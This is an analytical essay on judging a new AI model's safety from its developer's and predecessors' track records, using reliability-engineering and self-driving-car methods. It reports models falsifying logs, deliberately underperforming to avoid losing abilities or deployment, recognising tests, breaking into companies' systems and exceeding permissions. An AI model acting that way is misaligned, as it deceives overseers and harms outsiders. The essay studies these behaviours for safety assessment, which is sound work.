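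Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI failures with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and later landed on the moon in six of seven attempts. When a language model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it.

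A track record of fixed problems is weaker evidence than it seems unless the developer can explain why each fix worked. Some of the fixes are real, though. Collier notes that hostile outbursts like those of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot became extremely rare in ChatGPT, which by then had 700 million weekly users. But she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that techniques that worked on a 2023 chatbot may not work on much more capable systems.

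In December 2025, a Lawfare review concluded that the book's thesis depends on three open questions, one of which is what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The events of 2026 are relevant to that question.

### What 2026 added

Barak's prediction of growing failures was fairly accurate. During 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems, left extensive evidence and did limited damage. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their testing or monitoring in response to their models' behaviour, and OpenAI withheld a model. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people had met earlier warnings with indifference, and this response was stronger than that.

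Anthropic's models had shown milder recklessness before these incidents, so the incidents are better explained by a trait that becomes dangerous with capability than by a model that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave. But earlier signs help only if someone notices them in time, and Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August.

The evidence on whether models know when they are being tested is less comforting. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) examines o3's written reasoning at different stages of its training. It defines "metagaming" as any reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored that goes beyond the task's own scenario. During a part of training that rewarded only success at tasks, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not trained o3 on alignment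 tests at that stage, so the habit seems to have come from learning to earn rewards in general.

Later safety training had mixed effects. The table compares the model near the end of that earlier stage with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
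| Deliberately scoring badly to avoid losing abilities or being kept out of use | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

The log test looks like a great success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. A good track record is ambiguous in the same way. A researcher who co-wrote an earlier OpenAI study of scheming predicted in the debate with Barak that observed misbehaviour would fall towards zero in any case, as models became more aware of their situation and developers trained against the misbehaviour they could see.

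These figures follow one model through training, so they don't show that each release recognises tests better than the last. OpenAI does report the same rise in more recent training runs, and The Information reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos mentioned more often than its predecessors that it was being tested.

Records of real use have the advantage that good behaviour in them is unlikely to be put on for testers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify samples, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but it recognised some traditional tests almost every time. A model that behaves well in ordinary use could still be waiting for a chance to take over, because it can believe that a conversation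 is real and also know that the conversation offers no such chance. OpenAI adds that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Recognising a test also requires only ability, and OpenAI's findings don't show that o3 had a hidden plan. OpenAI found no sign of a malicious persona in the model's reasoning. In samples of real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. The findings do weaken the claim that models are too limited to hide anything, since a model that reasons about who is watching has one of the skills it would need. That reasoning can also be wrong, as when Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation.

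### Larger steps between releases

All the gradualist replies depend on how much each model differs from the last. Barak doubts that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a single short training run, and he expects the difference between successive models to stay modest. In 2026 that difference varied a good deal, and the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was unusually large. GPT-6 Astra's predecessors have no track record on attacks that need the Critical level of cyber capability, because none of them reached that level.

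Progress that is steady on average can also hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Bensinger writes that the sudden improvement in the book's takeover story is based on the jump OpenAI's o3 had then just made on ARC-AGI, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzles. He thinks the field regularly makes jumps of that size, and that they form a fairly smooth curve only from a certain point of view. It is hard to predict from weaker models' failures on a task which successor will be the first to succeed.

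The gap in capability between one model and the next may grow. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at the current rate will take place in one year, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much bigger acceleration. A developer that releases a model every three months would then make nine to fifteen months of progress, at today's rate, between releases. It would also have less time to study each model before building its successor.

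Collier points out, however, that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost instantly from village idiot to Einstein, but models have spent years in between. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a major source of hope, though he expects the period to last years rather than decades and thinks people are ignoring the warnings it provides. This gradual progress gives an assessor some reassurance when the next model is a modest step beyond a well-studied one, but much less when the step is large, even if all the earlier steps were small.

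### Which failures the argument covers

The case for starting afresh largely doesn't apply to frequent, visible faults. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as producing sexual content that OpenAI prohibits or deceiving users about the use of tools. For nine of them, GPT-5.4's rate in real use was within a factor of 1.5 of its predecessor's. Starting afresh would have discarded a good prediction for those nine. The other eleven changed by more, but the old rate was still a reasonable starting estimate.

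| Kind of failure | Could earlier models have shown it? | Value of their clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Common faults in ordinary conversation | Yes | High, if training and use are similar |
| Severe accidents within the earlier models' abilities, such as deleting a company's data | Yes, where they had the access | Depends on how many relevant tasks they did |
| Recklessness that does more harm in a more capable model | Yes, in a milder form | Some for how often it occurs, little for how much harm it does |
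| Harm that needs an ability no earlier model had | No | None |
| Harmful aims that a model hides until it can succeed | Only by mistake | Some if the earlier models were poor at hiding things, less as they improve |

The argument discounts only good records. If earlier models lied to users or broke out of their sandboxes, those failures still count against a much more capable successor trained in a similar way, because unsafe training methods are more likely than safe ones to produce such failures.

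Starting afresh also has different consequences for the last two rows of the table. When a model gains a new ability, it starts its own record, and a period of limited, closely watched use can show how it handles that ability. If the worry is that a model is waiting for a chance to misbehave, its own months of good behaviour have the same defect as its predecessors' years, because a waiting model would behave well then too. Evidence about that has to come from other sources, such as tests in which the model believes it has a real chance to misbehave, or research into its internal workings.

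## Judging the developer as well as its models

Even if the evidence about a new model has to be gathered from scratch, its developer already has a history of finding, reporting and fixing problems. Some people expect the company to handle its next release well because it handled past ones well. Altman may have meant this when he answered a question about departing safety staff by pointing to OpenAI's track record. This argument can hold even if the new model doesn't resemble the old ones, but only if the company keeps working in the same way and its methods still work on models that are harder to control.

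### Process evidence

In engineering, process evidence is information about how a developer makes its products, as opposed to results from testing or using one product. It covers the developer's methods, tools and staff, and how reliable its earlier products were. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously assessing software reliability and safety*, explain why an assessor needs it with the example of two programs that pass the same number of tests, one written by the best developers on the market and the other by unskilled amateurs. A calculation that uses only the test results, such as the 3/n bound, gives the same answer for both.

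They illustrate the effect with invented figures for software that may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands.

| Development process | Evidence | Expected failures per 100,000 demands | Chance that the software misses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | Process only | 9 | 21% |
| Mediocre | Process and 10,000 passed tests | 3 | 5% |
| Improved | Process only | 3 | 5% |
| Improved | Process and 10,000 passed tests | 2 | 1% |

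In this example, the better process and the 10,000 tests each cut the odds of an unacceptable program about fivefold, so knowing that the process is good is about as informative as the tests. But one in twenty programs from the better process still misses the target, and the assessor can't identify those programs from evidence about the process.

For much rarer failures, 10,000 tests would reveal little, and the conclusion would rest mainly on evidence about the process, which is also hardest to get for such failures. In 1996 Strigini and Fenton knew of only two organisations, an IBM unit in Houston and Hitachi in Japan, that even claimed to have both a repeatable process and measured high reliability. Companies could earn a "maturity" rating for their methods, but there was no evidence that those with higher ratings made more reliable software. An AI company's safety policy likewise describes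 a process, and an assessor can't turn it into a failure rate without figures on how the resulting models behaved.

Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, warns that past success by a developer or its methods does not guarantee that its next program will be reliable. He describes the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The case for meeting that target drew on the quality of the software's production as well as on testing and extensive analysis. Regulators weren't confident enough in that figure but accepted one in 1,000, and they licensed the plant only after deciding that a separate hard-wired system was ten times better than they had thought. By 2007 nobody had reported a failure of the software in operation. It may well have met the stricter target, but the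 evidence about how it was produced was not enough to establish that in advance.

### Which conduct is informative

A developer's conduct is evidence of care if a careful company is much more likely to engage in it than a careless one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the think tank GovAI, counts twelve companies with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so having one is weak evidence. Withholding a finished model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence.

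The number of problems a developer finds before release is ambiguous, because good tests and bad training both increase it. The share it finds before release is more useful. If 20 serious problems in a model eventually come to light and the developer found 16 of them before release, its checks caught 80%. This figure comes out too high if the developer stops looking for problems after release, so the assessor also has to consider how hard it kept looking.

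How quickly a developer corrects a problem depends on how long it takes to notice the problem and how long it then takes to fix it. A company that fixes problems quickly may still be slow to find them. OpenAI took only days to notice that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic and began reversing it at once, whereas Anthropic took about eleven months to notice that some of its filters were off. Both companies published an account of what had gone wrong, which counts in their favour.

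An assessor can also compare a company's earlier risk forecasts with what happened. If the company made 20 separate forecasts with 95% confidence, about one should have been wrong. If five were wrong, its confidence was almost certainly too high, because a forecaster who deserved 95% confidence would get five or more wrong only about 0.3% of the time. Nobody can score Anthropic's ratings this way, because "very low" has no probability attached. A developer that wanted credit for its judgement could publish numerical forecasts of smaller events, such as how often a new model will try to leave its sandbox in the first month of internal use.

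A company's promises are most informative when keeping them starts to require a large sacrifice. Its having kept ten promises that required little sacrifice is little evidence of what it will do then.

### The errors Anthropic admitted

In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think the errors posed significant safety risks with that model, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

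In about 8% of the task attempts in the model's reinforcement learning, one error gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic had meant to withhold. This can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to a model's aims, though Anthropic doesn't know how much difference it made. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

METR had already found confusion inside Anthropic about a closely related question when it reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report. Two problems in the same area are more worrying than two unrelated ones, because the second suggests that the first did not lead to a thorough enough check.

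Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not known how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first let staff use the model. The most concerning behaviour appeared in complex work during that early use, and the company's tests had not revealed it. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised the model for gaining extra permissions or deleting things destructively. It made these tasks unlike its tests so that it could still use the tests to check fairly whether the training had worked.

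The forecast was therefore poor, but the correction was fairly good. Anthropic limited the damage by using the model internally first, and it published errors that outsiders would probably not have found. But handling one model well did not prevent a mistake with a later one. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 without tasks that would have taught it to accept failure, and later regretted leaving them out.

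### Whether the company is still the same

A company's record is evidence about the organisation as it was when it built that record. If the rules, staff or commercial pressures have changed since then, the record is weaker evidence about the next release, just as a model's record is weaker evidence about its behaviour after retraining.

#### Rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, that governments had moved slowly, and that a company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone.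 An executive also questioned making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund are more favourable, though their first reaction was negative. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. But Williams and Freund add that many people thought the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

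Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so experience with those is still relevant. The change removes a reason to expect the company to pause if those safeguards are inadequate for its next model. How much confidence an assessor should lose depends on how likely a pause was before the change, and Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals. It will publicly grade its progress on these goals but does not treat them as binding. This should at least produce a record of promises that outsiders can check. The rules are still changing. Four versions took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, according to Anthropic's published list, after more than nine months without a change.

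#### Staff

On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that an OpenAI investigation had found violations of company policy. The three were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes a letter in which they gave OpenAI's safety oversight groups a different account.

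Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it can't do its work without a high degree of trust, but it gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

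Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, even by people whose work it values. But the researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, staff may report fewer problems to outside evaluators, and OpenAI's record will look better as a result. An assessor should therefore assume a somewhat lower detection probability for OpenAI's record after October 2026, unless evidence shows that staff still speak freely, such as further unflattering findings from evaluators with inside access.

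Anthropic's staff has changed mainly through growth. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 and that it now has more than 5,000 people. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. This evidence is thin, but such a problem would appear in public records of model behaviour only much later.

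#### Commercial pressure

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors can now punish a delayed release by selling their shares. But Anthropic's prospectus warned them that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, so they can hardly call a delay for safety reasons unforeseeable.

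The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public declaration that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests, and racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Gary Marcus and Nate Soares. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

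In Nolan's article on the wider criticism, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to show it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially. The spokesperson said it remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre.

The number of signatures should carry little weight, because most signers have no inside knowledge of Anthropic. The individual charges are more useful, since outsiders can check some of them. For example, Anthropic did drop its pause commitment, though people disagree about whether that was reckless or honest. The statement offers no new evidence about how Claude models behave. It also doesn't help anyone choose between developers, because its introduction describes Anthropic's rivals as part of the same race.

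People inside the companies are better placed to judge. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

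The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But their concern is about the next models, which have no record of public use. It also makes the public record harder to interpret. If a company releases only the models it considers safe, a clean record is evidence that it decides well what to release. To judge whether its training produces safe models, an assessor would also have to know about the models it held back.

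### Why companies that report more look worse

Much of the evidence about Anthropic's mistakes comes from Anthropic. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year. One searches its logs thoroughly, finds eight and publishes them all. The other barely looks, finds two and publishes one. Anyone who judges safety by the number of published incidents will think the second developer is eight times as safe, and the first will learn that searching is bad for its reputation.

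A record without incidents can even be a bad sign. In an example from Littlewood's lecture, an assessor is at first 99.6% confident that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The program then passes more than 17,000 tests, and the assessor's confidence falls to 66.8%. The assessor had some doubt about the checker that decides whether each result is correct, and such a long run of passes could mean that the checker can't recognise a failure. The assessor also thinks a faulty checker and an unreliable program tend to go together, so growing doubt about the checker reduces confidence in the program.

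Other starting beliefs don't lead to this result, and Littlewood was unsure how often it would arise in practice. But it is easy to imagine with AI. If a developer has hundreds of millions of users and has never reported a serious problem, an assessor may reasonably suspect that it isn't looking for problems. A company that doesn't look for them is probably less careful in other ways too.

Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that "we can't trust [AI companies] completely to tell us about the safety of models". He also said that the tests companies publish before a release may not have reflected how they actually used the model (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). This need not involve dishonesty, since a company can accurately report the results of the wrong tests.

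Common reporting rules would make records easier to compare, and some exist. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund add that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and that the EU code calls for safety and security reports. They think the information called for is broadly consistent with what Anthropic includes in its own risk reports. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so its voluntary policy does not fully describe what the law requires of it.

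These rules make it harder for a company to publish nothing, but they don't make incident counts comparable, because each developer writes its own framework. Comparing the counts would require a shared definition of a serious incident and figures for how much of its models' use each company had searched. One incident in a thousand examined transcripts is a very different finding from one in a million, but each company would report a single incident. Anthropic's voluntary reports still rely largely on its own judgement, because it sets its own goals and decides what to leave out of the public versions, and its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

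For now, the fairest comparisons come from outsiders who run the same tests on every company's models, as Gray Swan does for cheating, because a developer can't improve its score on those tests by reporting less.

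## Deciding how much credit to give the next model

An assessor has to use what they learn about a company and its earlier models to make a decision about one release. The same track record can be good evidence about one kind of harm and useless for another, so it makes sense to decide how much credit to give it for each kind of harm separately.

Developers of self-driving cars already break the decision to deploy into separate judgments. When circumstances change, Waymo (2025) uses twelve acceptance criteria to judge whether its driving system is ready for the road, instead of relying on its overall record.

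### The order of decisions

For each harm, an assessor can make five decisions in this order.

1. State the claim, including the harm, the kind of use, the highest acceptable failure rate and the confidence required.
2. Decide whether the old record could have shown the failure. Only uses in which the earlier models had the ability and access to fail in this way count, and they count for less if people would have missed some of the failures.
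3. Set the no-worse confidence φ, the probability that the new model is at least as safe as the old one, and write down the reasons for it.
4. Work out what remains to be shown, using conservative Bayesian inference or another method whose assumptions fit the case.
5. Name in advance what would cancel the credit.

The order matters because people who already know how much testing a value of φ would save may choose φ accordingly.

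A good reason for φ explains what the developer changed, why the change should not make this harm more likely, and how that explanation could be wrong. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues suggest asking how often changes that analysts had verified as safer turned out to do harm.

Near misses should also cancel the credit. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that a developer putting a novel system on the road has to respond to every incident, including near misses, rather than wait for fatal crashes to accumulate. The assessor should also decide what the developer must do to regain the credit. In one scenario, Salako and Muhammad consider software with an engineering target of at most one failure in 1,000 decisions. If it fails once after a very long run without failures, it needs about 1,000 further successes to restore the earlier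 confidence. That figure assumes the software hasn't changed, but an AI developer would usually change the model after a severe failure.

### A fictional release

Suppose a developer has released five models, none of which has had a severe failure. Its sixth model can work for 40 hours without a person checking on it, whereas the earlier ones stopped after two. The developer also trained it with a new method that gives larger rewards for finishing long tasks. All numbers here and in the next table are invented.

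| Invented input | Dangerous health advice | Severe unauthorised action by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable rate | 1 in 10,000 health conversations | 1 in 100,000 long tasks |
| Rate the developer aims for | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Confidence required | 95% | 95% |
| Closest uses of the fifth model, with no known failure | 57,500 conversations reviewed by doctors | 3,000 two-hour tasks with administrator access |
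| Chance that someone would notice a failure | 80% | 50% |
| Confidence θ, before any use, that a model meets the developer's aim | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| No-worse confidence φ | 0.95 | 0.6 |

#### Bad advice to users

Here, dangerous advice means advice that a doctor would expect to cause serious injury if the user followed it. Similar people brought similar complaints to the earlier models, which could have given such advice at any time, so it could have appeared in their record. The developer hid some known dangerous answers among the conversations to estimate how many the doctors would miss. The doctors caught 80% of them, so the 57,500 conversations count as 46,000.

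The sixth model might be worse than the fifth, mainly because of the new training method. The developer gives both models the same 20,000 old health questions, and doctors count lesser mistakes, such as leaving out a warning. They find 240 in the fifth model's answers and 170 in the sixth's (these numbers are also invented). This is good evidence about dangerous advice only if lesser and dangerous mistakes rise and fall together. The assessor still allows a 5% chance that the sixth model is worse, so φ is 0.95.

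Such comparisons can take a lot of doctors' time. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* proposes using the old version of a program as a reference, so that people check fewer of the new version's results by hand. This would save less time with language models, because two models seldom word an answer the same way and someone has to judge whether the difference matters.

Without the fifth model's record, the developer would need to review about 9,400 of the sixth model's conversations and find no dangerous advice to reach 95% confidence. The record reduces that number by more than three-quarters, to about 2,100, which the developer can collect during a limited release. Even if the true rate of dangerous answers were at the acceptable limit, there would be only about a 19% chance of finding any in 2,100 conversations.

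The credit ends if doctors find a dangerous answer, if lesser mistakes become more common than they were with the fifth model, or if the developer retrains the sixth. The assessor also has to justify the limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations, which would still allow 100 dangerous answers a day across a million health conversations. If the limit and the developer's aim were both a hundred times stricter, the assessment would require about a hundred times as many reviewed conversations from each model.

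#### Unauthorised action by an agent

The second claim covers actions such as breaking into another company's system or destroying data without permission. The five earlier models completed 30 million agent tasks (another invented number), but most of those tasks were short and gave the model few permissions. The 3,000 tasks in the table come closest to the sixth model's work. Monitoring would have caught only half of any failures, so those 3,000 tasks count as 1,500. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore one in 500 tasks, which is 200 times the acceptable rate.

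No earlier model worked for more than two hours, so the track record doesn't show what an agent does after many hours of failing to get round an obstacle. It therefore doesn't support confidence that the next model will avoid failures that arise only in long work.

The assessor might still look for a reason to think that the new model is no worse. In the developer's simulations, the sixth model exceeds its permissions less often than the fifth on short tasks but more often on long ones. The new training rewards the model for finishing, which could explain this. A φ of 0.6 is therefore generous, and since it is no higher than θ, the old record adds nothing to the calculation.

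The sixth model would need about 256,000 long tasks of its own without a severe failure, even if the developer were certain to notice every one. At an invented rate of 2,000 long tasks a week, that would take about two and a half years. The record of the previous five models does not reduce this requirement, although it removed most of the work for health advice.

The developer doesn't have to wait that long if it limits what the agent can do. It could withhold administrator access, or have ordinary software block every irreversible action until a person approves it. If that software stays the same from one model to the next, its track record can still count, although the developer has to check that the new model can't get around it. Permission to use the agent should end if the agent tries to evade a restriction, even unsuccessfully, or if the monitoring stops. The assessor should also reopen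 the decision before the developer gives the agent more tools or longer tasks.

### Replacing the old evidence with new evidence

As people use the new model, its own record should gradually replace the borrowed one. The next table continues the health example. Its conversation counts allow for dangerous answers the doctors would miss, so a count of 1,700 corresponds to about 2,100 reviewed conversations.

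| Sixth model's counted conversations, all clean | Confidence with the fifth model's record | Confidence without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| 1,700 | 95.0% | 91.4% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| 30,000 | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Before release, the old record adds about four percentage points. After 30,000 conversations it adds only 0.3, so the assessor could drop it and avoid further argument about φ. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) likewise reports that evidence from before a change helps most when there is little experience after it. How much the earlier evidence helps depends on how strong the analysis of the change is.

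The confidence gained from old evidence is also limited. In the winter-to-summer example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios to 200 summer ones raised confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, where it began to level off.

### Extending use step by step

The agent has no useful evidence from elsewhere, so its record has to come from its own use. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes how to start using a system before anyone can show that its long-run failure rate is low enough. The assessor claims only that the system will probably get through its next period of use without a mishap. If it does, that period is added to the record and justifies a further, limited extension of use.

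The assessor starts with a probability that the system has no dangerous fault, or only one so rare that it would hardly matter over the period in question. For the remaining probability, the assessor assumes the failure rate that gives the most pessimistic forecast. With a starting probability of 92%, a clean record supports 95% confidence of no mishap during about five times as much further use. For example, two months of safe operation by a fixed number of vehicles would support that confidence for the other ten months of the year.

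If the number of vehicles grows steadily from the start, the same five-fold allowance lasts only about 1.45 times as long as the period already completed, because a larger fleet uses it up faster. An AI developer can add users much faster than a factory can add vehicles, so it should set each extension in tasks rather than months.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- The system and the way people use it stay the same.
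- Mishaps on different uses are independent and equally likely.
- Past uses are representative of future ones.
- No mishap has occurred, and someone would have noticed if it had.

A single mishap removes all the confidence. An upgrade invalidates the calculation unless the developer convincingly shows that the upgrade did not make the system less safe. Bishop and colleagues think the method could cover the whole life of a machine that does limited work in a controlled place, such as a truck in a mine, but suits only the early operation of cars sold to the public. A general-purpose agent is more like those cars, and its developer would have to leave the model unchanged throughout each stage.

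In the fictional release, the starting probability for the agent is only 0.6. If the assessor accepts 90% confidence at each stage, then under the same method each extension can be about 0.7 times the agent's total use so far. If the first stage were 1,000 clean tasks, the developer could allow 700 more, then 1,190, and so on. The total would pass 256,000 during the eleventh extension.

The 10% risk applies to each extension separately. Across the whole series, the chance of a severe failure could be as high as 40%, because the assessor starts out only 60% confident that the agent has no dangerous flaw. Stopping after the first failure limits further failures, but the first will already have happened.

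When a safety claim might be wrong, a developer can reduce the risk of early use more by checking the assumptions behind the claim than by claiming an even lower accident rate. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a claim of one accident in a billion uses. The assessor is 99% confident in the claim, but thinks the rate could be as high as one in 1,000 if it is wrong. The expected risk on the next use could then be about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong.

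Public authorities can require stages like these instead of leaving them to the developer. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* outlines five stages for self-driving cars, from driving with a safety driver in the car to full commercial service without one. Permits depend on performance.

### Who bears the early risk

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to this way of building confidence. In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that using early trouble-free testing to justify further testing exposes other road users to undue risk. He made the same criticism of phased releases of updates and of arguments that start from a system being "probably perfect", which would include Bishop and colleagues' method. In his slides *Test-centric safety assurance*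 (2022), he called safety testing without a driver in the car unsafe and concluded that building up the testing in steps won't fix this.

The objection is strongest for the first stage. Before the agent's first 1,000 tasks, there is no record of such work, and a clean result afterwards does not help anyone the agent harms during those tasks. The customer may have agreed to try a new agent, but a company whose system the agent breaks into has not, just as a pedestrian has not agreed to a road test. Koopman adds in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that the hope of saving lives one day does not entitle a company to be careless with other road users now.

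Bishop and colleagues have a partial answer. They assume that nobody would start even small-scale operation without some confidence in the system, and their calculation at least makes the remaining risk explicit. If the people responsible find a 40% chance of severe failure unacceptable, they shouldn't begin.

Koopman and Wagner accept that developers of self-driving cars will have to decide on release under uncertainty, without proof of safety. They want as much testing as practicable, rigorous engineering, close monitoring after release and a strong safety culture. They also say that a developer must expect the system to be acceptably safe before releasing it, and can't excuse low initial standards by promising to fix faults later. In his 2022 talk, Koopman suggested building up the safety case in steps, rather than relying on the amount of testing. For the fictional agent, this could mean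 that each new permission needs its own argument for why the safeguards would hold, and that a clean month alone would not be enough.

This seems the better rule for harms that could fall on outsiders. The developer should run the first stage on copies of real systems, with no route to the internet and with backups of anything the agent could destroy. Conditions on the copies differ slightly from those of real work, so these tasks count for less when the developer asks for the next extension. A person who approves every important action could make the first real tasks safer, provided the developer counts each dangerous action the person blocks as a failure by the agent.

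### Common mistakes

An assessor can easily count the same evidence twice. In the health example, the fifth model's 57,500 clean conversations are already part of the calculation, so they can't also justify setting θ at 0.9. The comparison on 20,000 old questions supports φ, so those answers can't also count towards the 2,100 that the sixth model still needs. The developer must also not have trained the model on those questions, a mistake that Koopman and Wagner warn can happen by accident.

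*Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* describes a related problem with repeating old tests after changing a program. These tests can catch old faults that have returned, but they give a biased estimate of reliability because the changes depended on the earlier results. If engineers have fixed the ten failures that a set of tests revealed, passing those tests again provides little information about other failures. A simple precaution is to list each data set beside the one number it supports.

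People may also choose φ to fit the release date. With a φ of 0.95, the sixth model needs 2,100 more reviewed conversations on health, but with a φ of 0.96 it needs none. No one can judge φ that precisely, so a release decision should not depend on the difference. The assessor can guard against this by recording φ before anyone calculates the remaining work, and then also showing the results for somewhat lower values, such as 0.94, which would require about 4,500 reviewed conversations.

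A favourable comparison may also reduce a developer's other duties. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories to the EU's code for general-purpose AI may not have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". An assessor who sees that phrase should ask which harms the comparison covered. The phrase might be justified for the fictional sixth model's health advice, but there is no good basis for applying it to unauthorised action.

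Small allowances can add up over many releases, as they can when the FDA compares new medical devices with earlier ones. If the developer lets each model's failure rate be up to 10% higher than its predecessor's, the rate after ten releases could be about 2.6 times the original. The assessor should therefore also compare every model with a fixed limit.

Small doubts add up too. Rushby, in *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, points out that if regulators are 90% confident that each of ten aircraft types is free of faults, they should expect one of the ten to have faults. Similarly, if an assessor judges ten harms separately for a single release and has a 5% doubt about each claim, the chance that at least one claim is wrong could be as high as 50%. The assessor should therefore limit the total doubt before dividing it among the harms, and allow the least doubt for irreversible harms.
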